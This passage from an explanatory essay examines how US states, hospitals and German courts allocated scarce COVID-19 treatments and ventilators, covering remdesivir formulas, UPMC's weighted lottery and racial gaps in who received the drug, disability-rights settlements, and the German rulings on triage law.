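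Fear of lawsuits was part of the reason. ASPR TRACIE counted 12 states that gave health workers specific legal relief and argued that, without it, structured triage was practically impossible. One Idaho clinician doubted that the declaration would carry much weight in court. Conditions also shifted between strained and critical, so officials could not easily tell when to declare a crisis. Political pressure affected some of their decisions.

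The frameworks also failed to cover some of the choices doctors faced. An Idaho intensive-care doctor had to choose between very sick patients already in the building and less sick ones in small hospitals four hours away, who might be in greater danger because of where they were. No scoring system took distance into account, and doctors could not use a points system for one hospital's patients to make that comparison. The transfer centre might have made it, but was sometimes unable to move anyone. Idaho's hospitals had been sending out many patients for months before the declaration, and MuckRock's *Idaho COVID-19 surge drove patient transfers, strained out-of-state hospitals, new data shows* reports that health workers compared the search for a bed to Tetris.

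*Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* reports on interviews with 41 people who practised triage in Washington State. Even in simulations, they struggled with uncertain prognoses and found that triage could conflict with their professional values.

### Fifty states divide remdesivir

Drugs were easier to ration by rule than ventilators because officials usually had days instead of minutes to decide, and nobody had to disconnect a patient. In May 2020 the US government authorised remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for severe COVID-19 and left the states to divide their supplies. More than 50,000 Americans were in hospital with the disease. Early shipments had gone to some hospitals that did not need the drug, while others with many patients got none.

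Kiptanui, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*, searched for each state's rules from that May to September. They found that 38 states had a method for dividing the drug among hospitals, of which 33 had made it public. The methods varied widely:

- Florida, Tennessee, Wisconsin and five other states sent the drug on request. Kentucky also served requests in order of arrival.
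- California allocated it at random among acute-care hospitals, and Virginia also used random selection.
- Colorado, Utah and Washington went by the number of COVID-19 patients in each hospital. Louisiana required at least five such patients, and Kansas at least three.
- Texas chose 14 communities, and West Virginia placed its supply in four hospitals that passed it on to others.
- Pennsylvania, Iowa and Minnesota used formulas based on averages over several days.

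The formulas show how a medical assumption can act as a fairness weight. Pennsylvania and Iowa added the number of COVID-19 inpatients to the number on ventilators, so a ventilated patient apparently counted twice. Minnesota counted only inpatients who were not on ventilators. For example, one hospital might have 60 COVID-19 inpatients, 20 of them on ventilators, and another might have 40, none on ventilators. If the two hospitals divide 100 courses, Pennsylvania's formula gives the first 67 and the second 33, while Minnesota's gives each 50.

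Doctors did not yet know which patients benefited most from the drug, so neither formula was plainly wrong. But calling either one "proportional to need" would have hidden a disagreement about who needed it.

Distributing the drug by request has a different weakness, because it favours hospitals whose staff have time to fill in forms. New Jersey supplied every acute-care hospital, partly to stop privileged patients from seeking out one that had the drug. Illinois directed supplies to hospitals with the most critically ill patients, to those serving people with little or no insurance, and to those treating large communities of colour.

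Such measures were unusual. Only ten of the 33 public methods contained any language about equity, and much of it was a promise not to discriminate, which did not change any hospital's share. Kiptanui and colleagues examined documents rather than deliveries, so their study does not show whether states with equity language divided the drug more fairly than states without it. The states' advice on allocation within hospitals also conflicted. Minnesota told doctors not to use first come, first served, while advisory committees in Iowa and New Jersey recommended it for eligible patients.

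### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre used a formula to rank individual staff for about 5,000 first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The first group included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training. Many residents and fellows were treating COVID-19 patients every day, while some of the people ranked ahead of them were working from home.

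MIT Technology Review published the formula that month. The formula gave points for age, for the record of infections in a person's job and department, and for categories in California's state guidelines. It gave no points for contact with COVID-19 patients. Residents were too young to earn many points for age, and because they rotate between departments, they had no fixed location to enter in the calculation.

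Each input had a sensible purpose, and the calculation treated everyone by the same rules. The residents protested anyway, and Stanford's leaders apologised and promised to change the plan. A hospital can easily check for this kind of failure by counting the people selected in each job before it announces the list. At Stanford, that count would have shown seven residents, a number that would have been hard to justify.

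### A lottery with two tickets

A year later, the UPMC health system in Pittsburgh used a lottery to allocate another scarce product, tixagevimab with cilgavimab. People with weak immune systems could take this antibody combination to prevent COVID-19, since vaccines often protected them poorly. On December 21, 2021, Pennsylvania told UPMC to expect 450 courses, while more than 200,000 UPMC patients might have qualified.

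*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee of clinicians and community representatives designed the draw in two weeks. Its co-authors include three of the economists who developed the theory of reserves. The committee rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors, because both would favour patients with better access to care. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 people with the most severely weakened immune systems. Staff found them by searching medical records, so nobody had to apply.

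Everyone received one entry in UPMC's lottery, and people in neighbourhoods that scored 80 or above on the Area Deprivation Index received two. Homeless people counted as living in a neighbourhood that scored 100. State guidelines did not allow UPMC to consider race directly. Staff who could not see patients' names or backgrounds ran the draw with a random number generator, and two of them checked that the draw followed the protocol.

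Of the eligible people, 1,800 lived in the disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 9,034 lived elsewhere. If each disadvantaged resident has *k* entries, their expected share of the courses is about

1,800*k* / (1,800*k* + 9,034).

If every patient had one entry, the 1,800 patients given double entries would have held 16.6% of all entries (1,800 / 10,834). With two entries each, they held 28.5% (3,600 / 12,634), which corresponds to about 128 courses. They received 131 courses (29.1%) in the actual draw, so the lottery worked as designed and the small difference was due to chance. Compared with an unweighted draw, in which every patient's chance of selection would have been about 4.2%, the double entries raised these patients' chance to about 7.1% and lowered a single-entry patient's to 3.6%.

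The number of entries is a fairness weight that people can understand without mathematics. Three entries would have raised the expected share to 37.4%, and a committee can debate whether that is too much. It is less clear whether the weighting worsened health outcomes. People in crowded housing or in jobs they could not do from home were more likely to catch the virus, so favouring their neighbourhoods may have prevented more infections, but the study did not measure this.

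The effect by race was smaller because the index measures race only indirectly. Of the eligible Black patients, 44.6% lived in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, compared with 14.5% of white patients. But there were far more white patients, so 1,421 of the 1,800 people with a second entry were white and 342 were Black. Double entry was expected to raise the Black share of the courses from 7.1% to 8.8%, and the actual share was 9.1%, or 41 people. Even if UPMC had drawn only from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, the expected Black share would have been 19%. The weighting did not help the other 425 Black patients, who lived elsewhere. The correction in the Pittsburgh critical-care framework has the same limit.

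### From the draw to the injection

Of the 450 people selected, 125 received the drug, 181 declined it, and 86 did not answer repeated calls. Another 46 were found to be ineligible, for instance because they had COVID-19 or were in hospital. The remaining 12 accepted but never got the injection. Three of the 125 recipients were Black.

The published counts show how many people remained after each step.

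| Step | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in the draw | 41 | 402 |
| Reached by phone | 31 | 327 |
| Still eligible | 24 | 289 |
| Accepted the offer | 6 | 127 |
| Received the drug | 3 | 118 |

Black patients dropped out at a higher rate at every step. The widest gap based on more than a handful of people was in acceptance. Among patients who were reachable and eligible, 25% of Black patients said yes, compared with 44% of white patients. If selected Black patients had received the drug at the same rate as selected white patients, 12 would have received it instead of three. The numbers are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

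As a result, the racial gap reversed between the draw and the injection. The draw selected 5.3% of eligible Black patients and 4.1% of eligible white patients, but 0.4% and 1.2%, respectively, received the drug. A modeller who calculated the demographic parity ratio from allocations would have found a modest advantage for Black patients, although white patients were three times as likely to receive the drug.

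About 28% of the people selected received the drug, whether or not they lived in a disadvantaged neighbourhood. The second lottery entry therefore kept its full effect, and residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods were twice as likely as others to get the drug (2.0% against 1.0%). Most of these residents were white, so fair allocation led to fair receipt for disadvantaged neighbourhoods as a whole, but not for Black patients.

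UPMC had tried to remove the obvious obstacles. It opened 22 injection sites, arranged transport in some areas and had staff explain the drug in plain language. It also planned to offer home injections everywhere, but a shortage of nurses limited them to Allegheny County. The drug was free, but patients could be charged for the injection, and people who refused often mentioned cost.

The way UPMC made the offer may have mattered more. Patients got a call from a stranger about an unfamiliar drug that had only emergency authorisation. They could take a week to consult their own doctor, which helps most if they have one they see regularly and trust. McCreary and colleagues considered making the offers through doctors' offices, but the records did not reliably show who was treating each patient's immune condition, and doctors would have had to refuse patients who had lost the draw. The researchers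 also suspect that Black patients' records were more often incomplete, which would explain some of the failed calls. They did not test how much any of these causes contributed.

*Implementation of an Approach to Equitable Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hamilton, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, in Philadelphia, offered the same drug through the specialist clinics that already treated most of the eligible patients, which UPMC could not do. Each clinic's supply matched its number of eligible patients, and staff could use the Area Deprivation Index to give priority to poorer patients. Over a year, 26% of eligible white patients received at least one dose, compared with 13% of Black patients. After adjusting for age, diagnosis and neighbourhood, white patients' odds of receiving a dose were still 1.85 times those of Black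 patients. Patients from the least disadvantaged neighbourhoods also had higher odds than those from the most disadvantaged.

The Philadelphia team did not record why people went without the drug, so their results cannot show whether an offer from a familiar clinic helped. Interest in the drug also fell when laboratory tests suggested it worked less well against new variants. But the shortage lasted only the first several months. For most of the year the hospital had enough doses for every eligible patient, so a better rule for dividing them could not have closed the gap by itself.

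## What the law allowed a rule to count

UPMC's committee could legally weight its lottery by neighbourhood but not by race, and hospitals that ranked patients for ventilators and beds also faced legal limits. In an optimisation model, such limits are hard constraints, so an unlawful plan is ruled out however many people it would save, whereas enough extra survivors can outweigh a fairness penalty. A law can rule out an input (a patient's age), an objective (saving the most life-years) or an action (moving a ventilator from one patient to another).

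### Settlements over American triage plans

The civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces bans on disability and age discrimination by recipients of the department's funding. On March 28, 2020, the office reminded states and hospitals that these bans still applied in the emergency. Disability groups filed complaints against state triage plans, and the office negotiated changes.

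The first case concerned Alabama, where a 2010 state document allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia" and seemed to allow age cutoffs. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria remained on some state web pages, and it was unclear whether they still applied. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed to remove the old criteria from its websites, declare publicly that they were not in effect, and not write similar ones in future.

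| Announced | Plan | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2020 | Alabama | No exclusion of particular disabilities and no age cutoffs |
| April 16, 2020 | Pennsylvania | No automatic lower priority for listed disabilities; doctors assess each patient individually |
| June 26, 2020 | Tennessee | No exclusion by diagnosis; no use of long-term life expectancy; survival scores adjusted for disability; no lower priority for needing longer treatment because of age or disability |
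| August 20, 2020 | Utah | As in Tennessee, but no lower priority for needing longer treatment for any reason |
| January 14, 2021 | North Texas | New protections against excluding older and disabled people |
| May 25, 2021 | Arizona | Only short-term survival counts; survival scores adjusted for disability; no lower priority for needing longer treatment |

The North Texas guidelines were regional because Texas had no statewide plan. Disability Rights Texas, an advocacy group, hoped they would become a model for the rest of the state. The American Hospital Association (2021) reported that the same announcement covered Southwest Texas, North Carolina and the Indian Health Service.

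Arizona's settlement was the office's tenth of the pandemic and the first after the Trump administration ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021). The two administrations therefore seem to have read the law similarly. No court tested that reading in these cases. HHS closed the first four cases in the table without finding anyone liable, so they show only what the office would accept. The practical effect is also uncertain, because hospitals hardly ever used such plans to rank patients.

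### What the settlements take out of a model

The changes could have very different drawbacks. A categorical exclusion is a constraint that sets *x*ᵢ to 0 for everyone with a certain diagnosis. Removing it can't lower the highest expected number of survivors, because the model can still set *x*ᵢ to 0 for a patient whose own chances are poor. It does require more staff time. Pennsylvania's original plan lowered priority for specific impairments, which a triage officer could read off a list. The revised plan described in HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) requires an assessment of each patient based on the best available medical evidence.

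Adjusting survival scores for disability should save lives if staff do it well. The brain component of SOFA, for example, uses a coma scale that gives up to five points for speech. A woman who has never been able to speak gets only one of these points even when she is fully awake, which adds two points to her SOFA score. This would raise a score of 7 to 9 and move her from the first to the second band of New York's rule, although her chance of survival is no lower. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020), the purpose of the adjustment is to have doctors judge disabled patients by their actual risk of death.

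#### Life expectancy and age

The ban on considering long-term life expectancy means that a rule can no longer aim to maximize life-years. In the earlier example, a woman of 70 had a 60% chance of surviving and 12 years to live, and a man of 35 had a 50% chance and 45 years. Under Tennessee's revised plan, the woman gets the ventilator. Giving it to her rather than to the man raises the expected number of survivors by 0.1 and lowers the expected life-years by 15.3. Emanuel and colleagues would have let doctors compare length of life between patients with similar prognoses, but the plans of Tennessee, Utah and Arizona no longer allow even that comparison.

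The Bazelon Center, a legal advocacy group that supported the Arizona complaint, defends the ban in *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). It argues that long-term predictions are speculative and depend on mistaken assumptions about how long and how well disabled and older people will live. This is a good objection to guessing one patient's remaining years at the bedside. It is a weaker objection to using averages from national life tables, but those averages would count against disabled and older people as groups, which the law is meant to prevent.

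Age is harder to classify because it also predicts whether a patient will survive the next few weeks. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) notes that the civil rights office asks for individual assessments based on relevant clinical factors, which may include age. A survival prediction that uses age as one of several inputs might therefore be lawful where ranking by age alone would not be. In the Rochester replay, ranking by age bands saved 12.5 more people per 1,000 than ranking by SOFA score, but nobody has shown how much of that gain a lawful prediction could keep.

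#### Length of treatment

The ban on considering how long a patient will need treatment could lead to the most deaths. Suppose a ventilator is available for ten days. One patient needs it for all ten and has a 70% chance of survival. Two others need it for five days each, one now and one from day six, and each has a 60% chance. Treating those two saves 1.2 people on average, while treating the first saves 0.7. A planner who may compare only short-term survival has to choose the first patient, which saves 0.5 fewer people on average.

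HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) justifies accepting such losses on the grounds that some people need longer treatment because of their age or disability and would get lower priority as a result. Tennessee's wording covers only those people. Utah removed the length-of-treatment criterion altogether, which protects more patients and spares staff from deciding why someone needs more time, but also rules out more of the plans that would save the most lives.

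Li and colleagues' neural network, which saved lives by favouring patients expected to have short stays, would be hard to defend under Utah's rule. Deleting an input might not remove this preference, since a network can predict a long stay from vital signs and chronic illnesses. The hospital would have to change the reward used in training, then check whether patients with equal chances of survival but different expected stays got ventilators equally often.

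Tennessee, Utah and Arizona also barred hospital staff from reallocating the personal ventilators that some disabled people use every day and bring to hospital. A modeller has to leave these ventilators out of the supply. The loss is probably small, because few patients own one. The rule also removes a reason for these patients to avoid hospital when they are ill.

#### The 2024 federal rule

HHS later turned part of this approach into a regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the main federal law against disability discrimination by recipients of federal money. It published the rule on May 9, 2024, effective July 8. Under the rule, recipients of HHS funds may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgement that the patient will burden others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. That September, Texas and 16 other states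 sued to overturn the rule, mainly over its treatment of gender dysphoria and of care outside institutions.

Another provision restricts measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life. This affects objectives such as the quality-adjusted life-years in Chen and Hooker's test. If a year with a disability counts as 0.7 of a year, ten more years for a disabled patient count the same as seven for someone without the disability. Supporters of the measure say it gets the most health from a fixed budget. Critics reply that a disabled patient who goes untreated loses ten years of life, however those years are weighted.

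### Points for race

In the winter of 2021–22, states were rationing new antiviral pills and antibody drugs for COVID-19. In December, New York's health department told doctors to treat non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor for severe illness, because of long-standing inequalities in health. Minnesota and Utah used scores that gave such patients two extra points. Conservative legal groups objected that this was unlawful racial discrimination, and both states dropped the points in January 2022. New York defended its guidance, and federal courts dismissed challenges to it that year because the plaintiffs had not shown that it had harmed them. The courts did not decide whether the guidance was lawful.

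Supporters of giving points for race argued that race helped to identify people at higher risk. If so, a score without it would prevent fewer deaths with the same number of doses. Opponents replied that doctors could ask directly about the illnesses and circumstances that cause the risk. They are right where those facts are on record, but hospital records are often incomplete, especially for patients with less access to care. Pennsylvania used neighbourhood disadvantage, which avoids the legal objection but identifies only some of the same people.

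The points were meant to reflect medical risk. Li and colleagues' network uses race for a different purpose, to even out the rates at which groups receive ventilators. That would probably be harder to defend in an American court, because a hospital could not justify it by a patient's own prognosis.

### Germany's duty to protect disabled patients

Germany had no triage statute when the pandemic began. Doctors used recommendations from DIVI, an association of intensive-care and emergency specialists. These recommendations ranked patients by their prospects of surviving intensive care. Nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the legislature had failed to protect disabled patients from discrimination. The Court upheld the complaints of eight of them on December 16, 2021.

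The Federal Constitutional Court's order, published in English as *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), starts from the ban on disability discrimination in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. The state must also protect disabled people from discrimination by others. The legislature can usually choose whether and how to do this, but it must act when lives are at risk and the people affected can't protect themselves. Experts had told the Court that doctors often misjudge disabled people's quality of life, and the legislature had passed no law to reduce that danger in triage.

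The Court accepted the chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion. It objected to using long-term survival, because people whose disability shortens their life, or whose doctors assume it does, would regularly come last. A model may therefore maximise the number of patients who survive the illness, but not the number of years they live afterwards. Tennessee and Arizona had drawn a similar distinction.

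The Court was also worried about two of DIVI's inputs, other illnesses and frailty. A frailty scale can make decisions faster and more consistent, but it may rate people as frail because they need help with daily life, even if they are as likely as anyone else to survive. The Court did not ban such scales, and it left the legislature to choose among setting criteria, requiring a second opinion or written records, and training staff.

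### One criterion and no withdrawals

The legislature responded by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act, in an amending act of December 8, 2022. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) dates the addition to December 14 and summarises the section's contents. Section 5c applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, normally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

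The section also banned ex-post triage, which means taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. In a model that runs day by day, this adds the constraint

*x*ᵢ,ₜ ≥ *x*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ for as long as patient *i* still needs the treatment,

where *x*ᵢ,ₜ is 1 if the patient has a bed or ventilator on day *t*. If the patient in the last bed has a 10% chance of surviving and a new arrival has a 60% chance, keeping the first patient there costs half an expected survivor.

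Fourteen doctors challenged section 5c with the support of the Marburger Bund, the doctors' union. According to CBP (2024), the Caritas association for disability services, they claimed that patients with better chances would die because others with much worse prognoses had the beds. CBP lists this as an objection to the survival criterion, but it applies better to the withdrawal ban, since ranking by short-term survival favours the patient with the better chance.

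Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) argued that the ban on withdrawal made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. In a full unit, a new patient competes only for beds that become free, so order of arrival decides most cases. Replays of patient records partly support this criticism. At Northwestern, daily reassignment raised survival even under a lottery, but New York's withdrawal rule often took ventilators from patients who would have lived. The effect of a ban on survival therefore depends on how good the withdrawal rule would have been.

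The German Disability Council replied that nobody should end a treatment that still makes medical sense because another patient supposedly has a better short-term chance. It argued in the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* of April 2026 that doctors' professional freedom must give way to the right to life and to protection from discrimination. This answers the doctors' claim about their own rights, but not the claim about the waiting patient, who also has a right to life.

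### The statute falls

The Constitutional Court declared section 5c void in an order dated September 23, 2025, and published on November 4. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), in the official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, confirms that the section violated Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. According to the Library of Congress, the Court reasoned that this freedom includes a doctor's choice of treatment and that only a valid law can restrict it. The Basic Law leaves to the 16 states any subject it does not assign to the federal legislature, and the Court found no assignment that covered these triage rules. Two of the eight justices dissented.

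The Court therefore did not decide whether a ban on withdrawing treatment is acceptable in itself, or whether it leads to more deaths. The doctors had also argued that section 5c violated their freedom of conscience, but that claim failed because they had not described specific treatment decisions. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the medical chamber in Bremen welcomed the result as a victory for doctors' freedom. Two days later, the federal and state disability commissioners pointed out in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the decision rested on formal grounds, and called on the states to agree on uniform protection.

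The decision applies retroactively, as if section 5c had never existed. Its criteria no longer bind doctors, but Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's note, warns of consequences for their risk of criminal liability. The 2021 order still obliges legislators to protect disabled patients. Until they act, it is less clear what binds a hospital, because the constitutional ban on disability discrimination does not directly bind private hospitals, and the 2021 order left open whether it binds staff in public ones.

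The states could pass rules much like section 5c, provided they meet the requirements of the 2021 order. In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Wahlen (2025), a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked what the city planned to do. Its health department answered on December 16 that the states were discussing a joint approach and that all 16 should have the same rules. In April 2026 the Disability Council was still calling for legislation.

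The Council wants to restore the withdrawal ban and add a stricter limit. It argues that once doctors find that several patients each have a real chance of surviving, they should not compare those chances, because doing so invites discrimination. Survival would then determine who is eligible but not who gets priority, so a model would have a constraint but no objective. In the invented case of 100 ventilators and two groups with survival rates of 0.6 and 0.4, all 200 patients would be eligible, and the Council doesn't propose a way to choose among them. A lottery would save about 50 people, compared with 60 if doctors could rank the patients.
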